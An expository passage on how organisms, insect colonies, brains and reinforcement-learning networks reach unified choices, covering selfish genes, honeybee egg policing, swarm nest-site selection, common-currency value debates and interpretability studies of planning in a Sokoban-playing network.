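Biologists say a gene has an interest in an outcome if the outcome leaves more copies of it in later generations. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) define intragenomic conflict as genes in the same genome having different agendas, or sets of such interests. Genes have the same agenda if they can reach the next generation only by the same route and with the same chance of success. Several features of animal reproduction put most genes in this position.

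Fair meiosis is one of them. An animal has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and meiosis is the cell division that produces its eggs and sperm. Normally each copy has an even chance of getting into any particular egg or sperm, so neither can gain at the other's expense. A gene can then do better only by helping the body have more offspring, which helps the other genes too. The genes have a common interest, as the two drivers did, although nothing in the body has to represent it.

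Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, have their own DNA and multiply inside the cell. If a fertilised egg received them from both parents, a type that multiplied quickly could crowd out one that supplied energy better. In most animals only the mother passes them on, so the mitochondria in an egg are nearly identical and selection among them has little effect. This creates a smaller conflict, though, because a son does not pass his mitochondria on.

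Most animals also start life as a single cell. This bottleneck makes the body's cells almost genetically identical, so a liver cell's genes can reach the next generation through an egg or sperm, even though the liver cell cannot. If an animal grew from a clump of its parent's cells, a mutant that multiplied at the other cells' expense could get into the clump and make up more of each new generation. Mutations during life still cause cancer, but a tumour usually dies with its host, and many damaged cells destroy themselves before they become dangerous.

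These mechanisms matter because every complex organism is descended from things that once reproduced separately. Genes came together in genomes, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Biologists call such steps major evolutionary transitions. According to *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* (2023), a modular design makes these transitions easier because it greatly reduces the harm from internal conflict. Patten argues in *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality* that internal conflict may also reverse a transition by breaking the collective up again, a possibility that theorists have hardly explored.

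### The parliament of genes

Genes can cheat fair meiosis, as those on the sperm-killing chromosome do. The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested that cheats seldom succeed because the rest of the genome forms a "parliament of genes" with a shared interest in suppressing them. *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models how this could work.

1. Suppose a selfish gene alters some trait of its carriers. As a result it gets into 80 per cent of their offspring instead of 50 per cent, but they have 30 per cent fewer offspring.
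2. A carrier that would have had 100 offspring now has 70. The selfish gene is in 56 of them instead of 50, so it spreads. An ordinary gene is in only 35.
3. A mutation elsewhere in the genome switches the selfish gene off, at a cost of 10 per cent of offspring. Carriers now have 90 offspring instead of 70, so the suppressor spreads too.
4. The selfish gene has lost its advantage and dies out.

A milder gene might get into 55 per cent of offspring while reducing its carrier's fitness by 5 per cent. It would also spread, but a suppressor would reduce fitness by more than it restored. Scott and West found that mutants that distort the trait more tend to replace such genes, until the harm is great enough for a suppressor to spread. They conclude that most selfish genes of this kind either do little harm or end up suppressed.

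The amount of distortion also depends on how many genes benefit from it. In women, genes on the X chromosomes and genes outside the cell nucleus both benefit from more daughters, and Scott and West estimate that these make up about 4 per cent of all genes. If selfish genes and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the model predicts that the average distortion over time will be 0.04/0.96, or about 4 per cent of what one unsuppressed gene would cause.

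Flies provide some evidence for the model. When researchers cross different species of *Drosophila*, the offspring can have a skewed sex ratio, because the cross separates hidden selfish genes from their suppressors. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes an X chromosome called *Paris* that has spread from south-east Africa through populations of *Drosophila simulans* over about two decades. It reached high frequencies and made populations strongly female-biased, but suppressors followed within a few years and restored the normal ratio.

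Selection often restores unity of purpose, but the chromosome in Okasha's fly example suggests that even a million years may not be enough. Price and colleagues report that the chromosome is more than a million years old and reaches a frequency of about 30 per cent near the US-Mexico border. Its distribution in the United States has barely changed in 80 years, and large studies since the 1940s have found no suppressor. The species can evolve suppressors, since one of its subspecies has completely suppressed a younger selfish chromosome. Price and colleagues suggest that the older chromosome may have accumulated genes that defeated earlier suppressors, but nobody yet knows how it kills sperm.

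### Honeybees that police one another

Insect colonies lack some of the protection that bodies have, because their members are not genetically identical. Worker honeybees cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker can therefore have sons of her own, and the colony can also rear the sons of the queen or other workers.

To see which of these males matter most to her genes, consider a single gene copy in a worker's body.

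- The chance that it is also in her own son is 1/2, because she passes on half her genes.
- For a son of the queen, the chance is 1/4. The worker must have got the copy from the queen (1/2), and the queen must have given the same one to her son (1/2).
- For another worker's son, suppose that the queen has mated with n males and each has fathered an equal share of the workers. If the copy came from the queen, the other worker has it with probability 1/2. If it came from a father, she has it only if they share that father, with probability 1/n. The total is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/n. She passes on half her genes, so the chance for her son is half of this, or 0.125 + 0.25/n.

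| Males the queen has mated with | Own son | Queen's son | Another worker's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Once the queen has mated with more than two males, selection favours workers that remove one another's eggs and leave the queen's alone. Selection still favours workers laying eggs of their own, because a worker's sons carry more of her genes than any other males. Honeybee queens usually mate with 10 to 20 males, so the theory predicts that workers will police one another.

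*Male Production* describes an experiment by Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher that tested this. They used forceps to move queens' and workers' eggs into cells in 15 colonies. Within an hour many of the workers' eggs had gone, while the queens' eggs remained, and all 15 colonies discriminated against workers' eggs. Visscher later used an inherited enzyme to work out who had laid 1,950 eggs in ordinary colonies (*Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, 1996). Workers seem to have laid about 7 per cent of the male eggs, though the data fit anything from 4 to 14 per cent. Yet only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. In Visscher's tests, about half of the remaining worker-laid eggs disappeared every 27 minutes.

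Comparisons between species also support the theory. Ratnieks reports that workers police eggs in all seven of the studied species where they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of the other 34. In a larger sample of ants, bees and wasps, workers' sons averaged 0.14 per cent of males in species where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14 per cent where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. Policing also deters workers from laying eggs, as fewer of them lay in species where it is more effective.

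Relatedness cannot be the whole explanation, however. Cape honeybee workers can produce daughters without mating, and a worker is as closely related to her sisters' daughters as to the queen's. Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks found in *Cape honeybees, Apis mellifera capensis, police worker-laid eggs* that the workers police anyway. They may do so because unregulated laying makes a colony less efficient, or because they inherited the habit from ancestors that benefited from it.

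In either case, no bee has to judge what is good for the colony. A worker that eats an egg only has to respond to some sign of who laid it, and as a result almost all the males the colony rears are the queen's sons. This unity of purpose depends on continuing conflict, because far more of the workers' eggs would grow into adult males if the policing stopped.

### A majority or an arbiter

The parliament of genes suggests that an organism's goal is whatever serves the majority of its genes. The biologist Alan Grafen treats organisms as fitness maximisers, and identifies an individual's interests with those of the largest group of its genes that are inherited in the same way. Scott and West similarly define the individual as the majority interest in the genome. David Haig objects in *Genetic dissent and individual compromise* that there may be no majority, especially when relatives interact,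 because relatives share some genes but not others. He therefore regards the organism as an arbiter among competing interests.

Part of this argument relies on genomic imprinting, in which a gene's effect depends on which parent it came from. Suppose that demanding extra milk raises a mouse pup's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, but lowers that of a later pup with the same mother and a different father by 30 points.

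- A gene from the father gains 10 points and loses nothing, because the later pup cannot have inherited that copy.
- A gene from the mother has an even chance of being in the later pup. It gains 10 points and loses 15, so it does better if the pup demands less.
- A gene that acts in the same way whichever parent it came from has a one in four chance on average. It gains 10 points and loses 7.5.

On Grafen's view, if most of the pup's genes are of the last kind, the pup's goal is to get the extra milk, and the mother's imprinted genes are a minority that favours a different outcome. On Haig's view, the amount of milk the pup takes may be a compromise that is best for none of the three groups. The pup can still be well adapted, with a sucking reflex and digestion that work well, even if its traits don't maximise any one quantity.

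The disagreement is partly about how often a clear majority exists. Scott and West modelled an imprinted gene for helping others and found the usual pattern, in which such genes either had little effect or were suppressed. But in their simulations the distortion was larger when the selfish group approached half of the genome, and the size of the distortion then depended on details such as the mutation rate. Grafen's view therefore seems right for most traits, and Haig's for those on which the genome is evenly split. The word "arbiter" could mislead, though, because it suggests a judge who hears both sides, whereas the amount of milk could depend simply on how active each gene is.

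Haig and others have also proposed that conflict between genes from the two parents might explain why people feel torn. Many imprinted genes are active in the brain, but *Does intragenomic conflict predict intrapersonal conflict?* (2016) calls the proposal speculation. Okasha takes no position on it, and unity of purpose in the evolutionary sense does not depend on it, since a person with no conflict between their genes could still be undecided about a job offer.

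Organisms remain unified despite selfish genes and cancers, which biologists call the paradox of the organism. In *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) distinguish selfish elements that distort transmission, by getting into more than their share of offspring, from those that distort the organism's traits. They argue that organisms usually keep control because the fitness of their parts is partly aligned with their own and because they can enforce cooperation. They also call for quantitative measures of conflict and "organismality", which would help to make the dispute between Grafen and Haig one about evidence.

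Ågren and Patten later edited *The Paradox of the Organism*, a book of essays on the subject. According to Publishers Weekly's review, one contributor argues that talk of conflict between levels of an organism is metaphorical, and that biologists should view selfish parts such as cancers as separate from the organism. This removes the paradox. But if a part no longer belongs to the organism once it stops cooperating, every organism is unified by definition, and the claim that selection produces unity can't be tested.

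### Coalitions of replicators

Most of this work explains how organisms stay unified. A 2026 essay on the website *Fruit of Preterition* proposes an account of how they form, called "Coalitional Darwinism". Its author wrote it in an AI safety research programme and hopes to apply the idea to neural networks, but the argument is about biology.

It starts from the fact that chance affects how many offspring an organism leaves. In a population of N, selection can reliably detect a difference in fitness of s only if

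|s| × N ≥ 1.

In a population of 10,000 organisms, chance outweighs any disadvantage smaller than one in 10,000. The essay argues that this can make selection act as if it looked ahead. Suppose a mutation reduces each carrier's fitness by one part in 20,000 but eventually makes its lineage 1 per cent fitter. The initial disadvantage is too small for selection to remove the mutation, and once the benefit appears, it is large enough for selection to favour the lineage.

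The author applies this to groups of replicators, which are things that copy themselves, such as genes or cells. When replicators live in many separate patches, cheats do better than cooperators within each patch, but patches of cooperators do better than patches of cheats. Some patches may then evolve ways to keep outsiders out, punish cheats and limit competition among their members. If the members also come to reproduce only together, selection can act on the patch as a unit. The patch is then an individual, and its members serve as its genome.

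According to the essay, some conflict will remain. If a part gains s by cheating and the whole loses r times as much, the cheating can persist when

1/N(parts) ≤ s ≤ 1/(r × N(wholes)).

With a million parts, 10,000 wholes and r = 1, a cheat can persist if its gain is between one in a million and one in 10,000. If cheating does ten times as much damage to the whole, the upper limit falls to one in 100,000. The author concludes that more selection does not always make an organism more coherent. The essay also describes the remaining conflict as a way of exploring new designs. For example, some introns began as parasitic DNA and probably gave rise to the machinery that cells now use to cut introns out of the RNA copies of their genes.

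The account of how coalitions form is plausible, and the evidence from insects fits part of it. The essay predicts that groups of less closely related members will depend more on policing, which is roughly what Ratnieks reports. But the author offers the steps from patch to individual only as "a proof of plausibility", and calls the derivation of the condition for foresight "very heuristic". The essay's main illustration also works only if its two tribes live apart. One lives in gardens, where each generation it has a 1 per cent chance of extinction and otherwise grows tenfold. The other lives on a heath, where it grows by a tenth each generation. The garden tribe will almost certainly die out within 1,000 generations, but if the two competed for the same land, it would crowd out the heath tribe long before that.

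The idea that conflict persists because it is useful is weaker still. Noise can explain why selection fails to remove slightly harmful parts, but then they would persist whether or not they later became useful. Noise cannot explain why the sperm-killing chromosome persists. Price and colleagues put typical populations of the fly in the hundreds of thousands, so selection should act on a disadvantage as small as about one in 100,000. In a population with too many females, a male that can father no sons has a far greater disadvantage than that.

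## How insect colonies and brains choose between options

Natural selection explains why most of an animal's traits help it reproduce, but not how a hungry and thirsty animal decides between food and water. Many neuroscientists think its brain values each on a common scale and then compares the values. Insect colonies are a good test of whether consistent choice needs such a scale, because they choose between complicated options without any central place for comparing them.

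### How a honeybee swarm settles on a nest

When a honeybee colony divides, thousands of bees leave with the old queen and hang in a cluster from a branch while scouts look for a new home. Possible sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to the bees, such as size, exposure to wind and safety from predators. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) notes that a scout typically checks only three or four of these, and checks them badly.

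1. A scout that finds a good enough site returns to the swarm and dances, which shows other bees where the site is. She dances longer for a better site.
2. Some of the bees that follow her dance inspect the site and come back to dance for it too. Better sites therefore gain supporters faster.
3. Scouts butt bees that are dancing for a rival site and give a short buzz, called a stop signal. A dancer that receives enough of these stops dancing.
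4. When enough scouts gather at one site (a quorum), they return and rouse the swarm, which flies there.

To study the butting, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues gave a swarm two nest boxes and marked scouts pink or yellow according to which box they visited (*Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, 2011). Scouts of each colour butted almost only dancers of the other colour, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Honeybee Democracy* (2012). Seeley and colleagues found that a bee typically followed a dancer for three circuits of the dance, then butted her and gave two or three signals, each lasting a fifth of a second.

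Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind* reports that, in the team's model of a swarm, the bees could not choose between two sites if they never headbutted one another or did so indiscriminately. They quickly agreed if each site's supporters butted only the other's. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two sites are equally good, with 31 scouts dancing for one, 29 for the other, and 40 uncommitted. Each hour, four uncommitted scouts discover each site for themselves, every ten dancers recruit five more, and 30 per cent of dancers lose interest. Headbutts act as stop signals and depend on meetings between the two camps, so they silence the same number of dancers in each.

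| Change per hour | Camp of 31 | Camp of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the site | +4 | +4 |
| Join after following a dance | +15.5 | +14.5 |
| Lose interest | −9.3 | −8.7 |
| Stop after butting | −10 | −10 |
| Total | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Losing ten dancers sets the smaller camp back more, so the larger camp's lead grows. If the same rates hold, the camps end up with about 73 and 3 dancers. If bees butted dancers from both camps alike, the larger camp would lose 10.3 dancers an hour and the smaller one 9.7, and the lead would shrink. Without butting, both camps would grow to 40, leaving only 20 scouts uncommitted. Recruitment would then be so slow that a camp of 41 would shrink and a camp of 39 would grow.

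The number of scouts dancing for each site decides the swarm's choice, but it doesn't measure how good the sites are. An observer who treated the final numbers as values would conclude that one site was more than 20 times better than the other, although the two are equally good. The length of a single scout's dance is closer to a common scale, because it combines whatever she noticed about the site. But it is only one bee's rough measure, and no bee has to collect these measures and compare them.

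The swarm can respond to how good its options are overall. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* analyses a model in which a swarm with two equally poor sites stays undecided, leaving time for a better one to turn up. If both sites are good, it picks one of them. The paper also notes that neurons in brain circuits seem to interact much as animals in groups do.

### Decoys in ants and slime moulds

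If a chooser scores each option on a fixed scale, adding a third option cannot change which of the first two it prefers. People often break this rule when the third option is a decoy, meaning one that is similar to one of the first two but slightly worse.

House-hunting ants like dark nests with narrow entrances. Suppose nest A scores 3 for darkness and 1 for its entrance, while nest B scores 1 and 3. A third nest, the decoy, has an entrance like B's but is brighter inside, so it scores 0 and 3. An ant that adds up each nest's points still finds A and B equal, with 4 each. But an ant that compares each pair of nests one feature at a time, counting wins and losses, will favour B once the decoy is present. Nest A wins twice and loses twice, while B wins twice and loses only once, because it beats the decoy on darkness and ties with it on the entrance.

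Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which researchers offered 26 ant colonies two nests that were about equally attractive. Adding decoys did not change the colonies' choices. Sasaki and Pratt (2011) then compared colonies with single ants in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, and found that a decoy shifted the single ants' preferences but not the colonies'.

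The likely explanation is that a single ant has to visit all the nests and compare them, whereas a colony does not. Sasaki and Pratt emphasise that the colony's decision emerges from local interactions among many ants. An ant that sees only nest A can't be influenced by a decoy that resembles nest B. The colony may choose more consistently because its members make fewer comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with the view that consistency comes from comparing everything in one place.

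However, an organism without a brain can lack this consistency. In 2011, the biologists Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould made of one huge cell that spreads towards food and avoids light. They offered it foods that differed in quality and in how much light fell on them. Its choices between pairs of foods fitted a consistent order, but its preferences changed when they added a third food. A test that offers only two options at a time can therefore make a chooser appear to have a fixed scale when it doesn't.

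### Must competing options share a scale?

Animals use the same muscles for many activities, so their brains have to prevent incompatible movements. The physiologist Charles Sherrington argued in 1906 that competing reflexes converge on a "final common path", which only one of them can control at a time. Later researchers, including the ethologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly, used this bottleneck to argue that the brain probably compares options using a single quantity. In 2012, the neuroeconomists Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued that there is good evidence for such a quantity in the human brain.

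In *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?* (2009), the philosopher David Spurrett rejects the strongest version of this argument, which holds that options cannot compete at all unless they share a scale. One of his later counterexamples is the giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other slugs' eggs. While it is laying its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. Eating and laying compete for the slug's time, and the hormone gives laying priority without anything in the slug representing the value of either.

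A more modest version of the claim applies only to animals that make fine trade-offs. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, which rats will work to obtain. They varied the amounts and sometimes offered both together. The rats treated a combination as worth roughly the sum of its parts, and gave up one reward when the other became large enough. Shizgal and Conover concluded that the brain must represent all such rewards "on a single, common dimension". The adding up is better evidence of a common scale than consistency alone, because a rat could choose consistently by always putting sugar first.

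In *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (2014), Spurrett distinguishes a pattern in an animal's choices from a quantity inside the animal that helps produce those choices. This resembles the difference between a single ranking and a common scale. For example, many birds lay close to the number of eggs that would give them the most surviving young over their lifetime. But there is little reason to think that a bird compares the values of different numbers of eggs, or that rewards could train it to lay more.

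### Why preferences might have evolved

Spurrett nevertheless thinks that many animals have such a quantity. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), he uses "preferences" to mean brain states that represent the value of the available actions, and argues that they evolved to help animals choose actions efficiently.

1. Actions have many kinds of cost, such as energy, water, time and danger, and many kinds of benefit, such as food, rest and mates.
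2. Most parts of the body have several uses, so doing one thing often means giving up another.
3. The best action therefore depends on the animal's needs and surroundings, and both keep changing.
4. An animal can make better use of its body if it values actions according to its current needs, for example by valuing drinking more when it is dehydrated.
5. Natural selection will therefore favour preferences if they can evolve and their benefits exceed the cost of the brain tissue and energy they need.

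In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett imagines an animal built like a Swiss Army knife, with a separate appendage for every activity. It would have much less need to decide which activity to do first, but its body would soon run out of room for more appendages.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks that most animals can manage without preferences. He expects internal signals such as hunger and thirst to be reliable, because all the parts of an animal's body benefit from its survival. Signals from outside can be deceptive, as when a cuckoo lays an egg that looks like a reed warbler's. If internal signals are reliable, a fixed order of drives could be enough, with an animal always fleeing if it detects a predator, otherwise drinking if it is thirsty, and otherwise eating. According to Spurrett's reading notes, *Important Sources* (Common Currencies, 2013), Sterelny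 is confident that primates have preferences but seems undecided about rats.

Spurrett replies that even honest internal signals can be hard to use. For example, artificial sweeteners trigger receptors that evolved to detect digestible sugar. The skin of the human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain has to combine these very uneven signals to tell whether the body needs warmth. The body's parts also do not always share interests, as selfish genes show.

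A fixed order of drives also wastes opportunities. A sea slug laying eggs beside a dead fish misses the meal. Very hungry animals often feed in places that better-fed ones avoid as too dangerous, which they could not do if avoiding predators always came first. An animal may also have to choose between options that serve the same drive. Herring gulls, for example, prefer to brood some eggs over others, depending on their size, shape, colour and position.

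These are good objections to a completely fixed order, but they do not establish that one scale covers everything an animal does. A hungry animal could tolerate more danger before it fled, without working out what food and safety are worth. Spurrett accepts this, and expects real preferences to be incomplete, spread around the brain and sometimes bypassed, because a complete system would be slow and use a lot of resources. He also suspects that part of the disagreement is verbal. Sterelny is mainly interested in states that represent goals, as human desires do, and if Sterelny's "drives" vary in strength with the animal's needs, they work much like Spurrett's preferences.

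### Signals of value in the brain

The best-known evidence for a common scale comes from monkeys choosing between juices. Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple juice, chooses four drops of apple over one of grape, and is indifferent between three of apple and one of grape. One drop of grape is then worth three of apple to that monkey. A neuron that signals value on a common scale should respond equally to these two amounts, even though they differ in taste and volume.

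Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices. Some neurons tracked the value of a juice on offer, and others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose. These responses did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on how the monkey moved to choose it. A third group signalled which juice the monkey chose, whatever its amount. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* counts these recordings among the main evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex represents value.

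Brain imaging in people covers a wider range of goods. Sripada cites studies in which the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex become more active as the expected value of a good rises, whether the good is food, money, an attractive face or a moral outcome. Activity in these regions also helps to predict how people trade one good for another. Walasek and Brown doubt that there is a universal scale, but they accept that activity in part of this area tracks the rate at which people exchange money for a look at an attractive face.

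Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, asked people to choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw on a screen or heard described. A program trained on brain activity during the visual trials could decode value in the spoken ones, and vice versa, so the signal was not tied to one sense. But imaging measures blood flow to large numbers of neurons at once, so it can't easily show whether the same neurons represent the value of different goods.

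A value signal could also exist without affecting the choice. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of this area disrupted monkeys' comparison of juices without changing how much they valued each offer. It concludes that neurons there help make the comparison. However, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats did not affect their choices between different foods.

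Results from different species and different parts of the area are hard to compare. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* adds that several other regions also carry value signals, and that interfering with those regions affects choices too. The brain may keep several copies of one value scale, or different regions may calculate different quantities that usually rise and fall together.

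### Choosing without calculating value

Hayden and Niv argue that the recordings don't establish a common scale. They accept that the brain can work out values when it needs to, but doubt that it normally chooses this way. For example, someone who is very thirsty and has nowhere to go can choose an orange over a car without working out what either is worth.

In an early study by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. To Hayden and Niv, this looks like the result of a comparison rather than an input to one. A supporter of the common scale can reply that neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust to the available options, as the eye adjusts to bright light. Some later recordings also found more stable responses. But if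 the signal always depends on the alternatives, it can't measure an option's value independently of them.

Most neurons in the area show no relationship to value. Of the rest, some respond more to better options and others respond less. Hayden and Niv suggest that the neurons may simply identify which option is present. If each neuron responded to three juices in a random order of strength, one in six would respond in order of value and another one in six in the reverse order, so a third of them would appear to track value.

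The brain could also learn what to do without storing what each action is worth. In one type of learning model, an action becomes more likely when it turns out better than expected and less likely when it turns out worse. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner may come to always take the third action, with action strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses as well as possible, but these strengths do not show that the fourth action is just as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

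People sometimes choose as this model predicts. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won money more often and, separately, which of two others lost money less often. When they then had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the losing option, which had been the better choice in its pair. Someone who compared the options on a common scale would have chosen the winning option, because a chance of winning money is better than a chance of losing it.

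Sripada replies that such learners still use a common scale while learning, because they need to combine different rewards, such as food and safety, into a total to decide whether an action turned out better than expected. Hayden and Niv largely accept this point about rewards, though they note that the totals need not be as consistent as economic values, so the two sides are closer than they seem. If Sripada is right, a brain may need a common scale to acquire good habits, but it can then act on them without comparing the options on any scale.

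Sripada makes a similar reply about simple rules, such as choosing the cheapest flat. People may not calculate the value of each flat, but they still have to decide which rule to use. Sripada cites experiments by Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths in which people's choice of rules fitted a model that learns how accurate and how time-consuming each rule is. The brain could likewise use a common scale to choose between whole systems. For example, one system might value option A at 12 and option B at 4, while another only recommends B. The brain can't compare a number with a recommendation, but it could compare how useful each system has been in the past.

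This is a plausible account of how people adapt to different tasks. It also makes the claim about a common scale much weaker, because a person could compare strategies on such a scale without ever comparing the options themselves. The brain may not even need to evaluate its strategies every time, since a habit or a fixed rule could determine which one to use.

### Competing actions and the tests that could decide

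The neuroscientist Paul Cisek doubts that the brain finishes choosing before it starts to plan a movement. In his view, when someone sees an apple and a glass of water, their brain starts preparing to reach for both, and the two partly prepared movements compete while further information favours one or the other. Cisek, quoted by Spurrett, describes behaviour as "a constant competition between internal representations of the potential actions".

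Recordings from monkeys' neurons fit this view. Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher found that neurons involved in producing an eye movement toward one of two targets were more active before the monkey moved its eyes if that movement was likely to earn more juice. Later work found that such neurons also respond to the value of social rewards. Value can therefore influence a choice within the circuits that control movement, without a separate stage at which the brain compares the goods.

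Monkeys can choose a good before they know which movement will get it. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, offered monkeys two juices and varied how far they had to move their eyes to choose each one. The monkeys learned these distances at the start but did not see the targets for their eye movements until later. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex signalled the choice before the targets appeared, so the monkeys had apparently decided between juices rather than movements. However, the delay may have encouraged this. An animal that finds food and water in the wild usually sees where both are straight away.

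Cisek's account is also compatible with a common scale. If two movements compete by suppressing each other, their levels of activity must be comparable in some way, as the numbers of dancing bees are. It is harder to tell whether a given level of activity represents the same value whatever the alternatives, but experiments can test this in several ways.

Hayden and Niv propose testing whether values add up. If two pictures each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice, a neuron that encodes value should respond to seeing them together for the first time roughly as it does to a single picture that promises 0.2. A neuron that merely recognises pictures would not be expected to respond this way. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no such test. In *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory reports a similar experiment that offered monkeys bundles of two juices. It found that neurons responded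 similarly to bundles the monkeys liked equally, even when the amounts of each juice differed. This is good evidence that the neurons combine the two juices into one signal, but a neuron that tracked the monkey's preferences could respond in the same way, however the brain arrived at them.

Another test is to change what someone chooses without changing what the options are worth. Drawing attention to a snack, for example, can make people choose it more often. If activity in a value region changes too, it may be tracking preference instead of value, and Hayden and Niv report that researchers have found such changes. But a study of monkeys points the other way. When experimenters offered two juices one after the other, the monkeys favoured the second. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* traces this bias to the comparison between the juices, not to the signals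 of what each was worth. The paper relies on those signals as a measure of value, which is the point in dispute. Still, a signal that stays the same while choices shift is the kind of evidence Hayden and Niv asked for.

Stimulating the brain could be a more demanding test. Suppose a monkey treats one drop of grape juice as worth three of apple or six of peach. An experimenter then stimulates the neurons that signal the value of grape until one drop is worth four of apple. If the monkey compares all three juices on a common scale, one drop of grape should now be worth eight of peach, even if the experimenter has never paired grape with peach during stimulation. If the monkey has instead learned a separate preference for each pair of juices, we have no reason to expect grape's value in peach to rise to eight drops.

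## What training produces in artificial systems

Researchers can read and change every unit in an artificial neural network, but can stimulate only a small fraction of a monkey's neurons, so it should be easier to find out whether a network compares its options on a common scale. But designers build some unity into these systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn reward, a number that the designers attach to each outcome. Many such programs also have an output that estimates how much reward is still to come. If one of these programs consistently pursues a single end, the reward explains much of that, as it did for the auction-based learners. It is more surprising when a network develops a way of comparing options that nobody designed.

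### One learner for each need

Standard reinforcement learning combines everything the designers care about into one reward. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) compares this with an alternative. A simulated animal moved around a grid and had to keep several bodily quantities near their ideal levels. In one version, a single deep Q-network, which learns to estimate the future reward from each possible move, received one reward covering all the needs. In the other, each need had its own learner and its own reward. The program added up the learners' estimates for each move and chose the move with the highest total.

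| Move | Food learner's estimate | Water learner's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| South | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| East | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The animal goes east, although neither learner puts that move first.

The version with separate learners learned faster, coped better when the environment changed, and needed fewer of the random moves that programmers usually add to make a learner explore. When the animal went to find food, the water learner gained experience of places it would not have led the animal to. In a fuller 2023 study, Zack Dulberg and colleagues found that separate learners also coped well as the number of needs increased.

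These results show that an agent can learn well without a single estimate of how well it is doing overall. But the agent still used a common scale, which its designers created by adding the separate estimates together to get the totals in the last column, so the results don't show that an agent can do without one. The deep Q-network is also an early design, and a better single learner might have done as well.

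### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one stands on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. A network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM plays it well, although its designers gave it no model of how the game works. It performs several rounds of calculation before each move, and it solves more levels when given extra rounds at the start.

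In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside one of these networks. They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's activity at each square, whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and became more accurate when the network had more time before its first move.

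To check that the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short path and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short path as one the player would never take and the long path as the one it would take. The player then took the long path in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on which layer they altered. The same method made the player push a box the long way round in 56 to 81 per cent of levels. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in about a third of levels at most.

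Bush and colleagues also saw the network drop routes that turned out to be blocked. This suggests that it evaluates its plans, but their only evidence for this was examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. They found that many of its internal grids, or channels, each stand for a direction. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right.

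1. It raises the numbers next to boxes and targets, which creates the first steps of possible paths.
2. It extends each path one square at a time, more strongly straight ahead than round corners.
3. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path that runs into them and erase it.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each reduces the other's number. The stronger one soon eliminates the weaker.

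The fourth step works much like the headbutting in a honeybee swarm. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, the network kept two equally good paths active instead of settling on one.

The numbers in the channels are a limited kind of common scale, since the network compares them to decide which way a box should go. Taufeeque and colleagues liken them to estimates of future reward, but the numbers do not reflect path length, even though each move reduced the player's reward by 0.1. The network usually chooses short paths only because they join up sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a level that had one path of 13 squares and another of 7. When they started the network with both paths drawn in except for the last two squares of each, it chose the longer one, which should have reduced the reward by about 0.6 more. When the longer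 path had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

An observer who saw only the network's ordinary play would say that it prefers short paths. That description is fair and consistent with a single ranking, but nothing inside the network represents the preference, which comes from how fast the paths grow.

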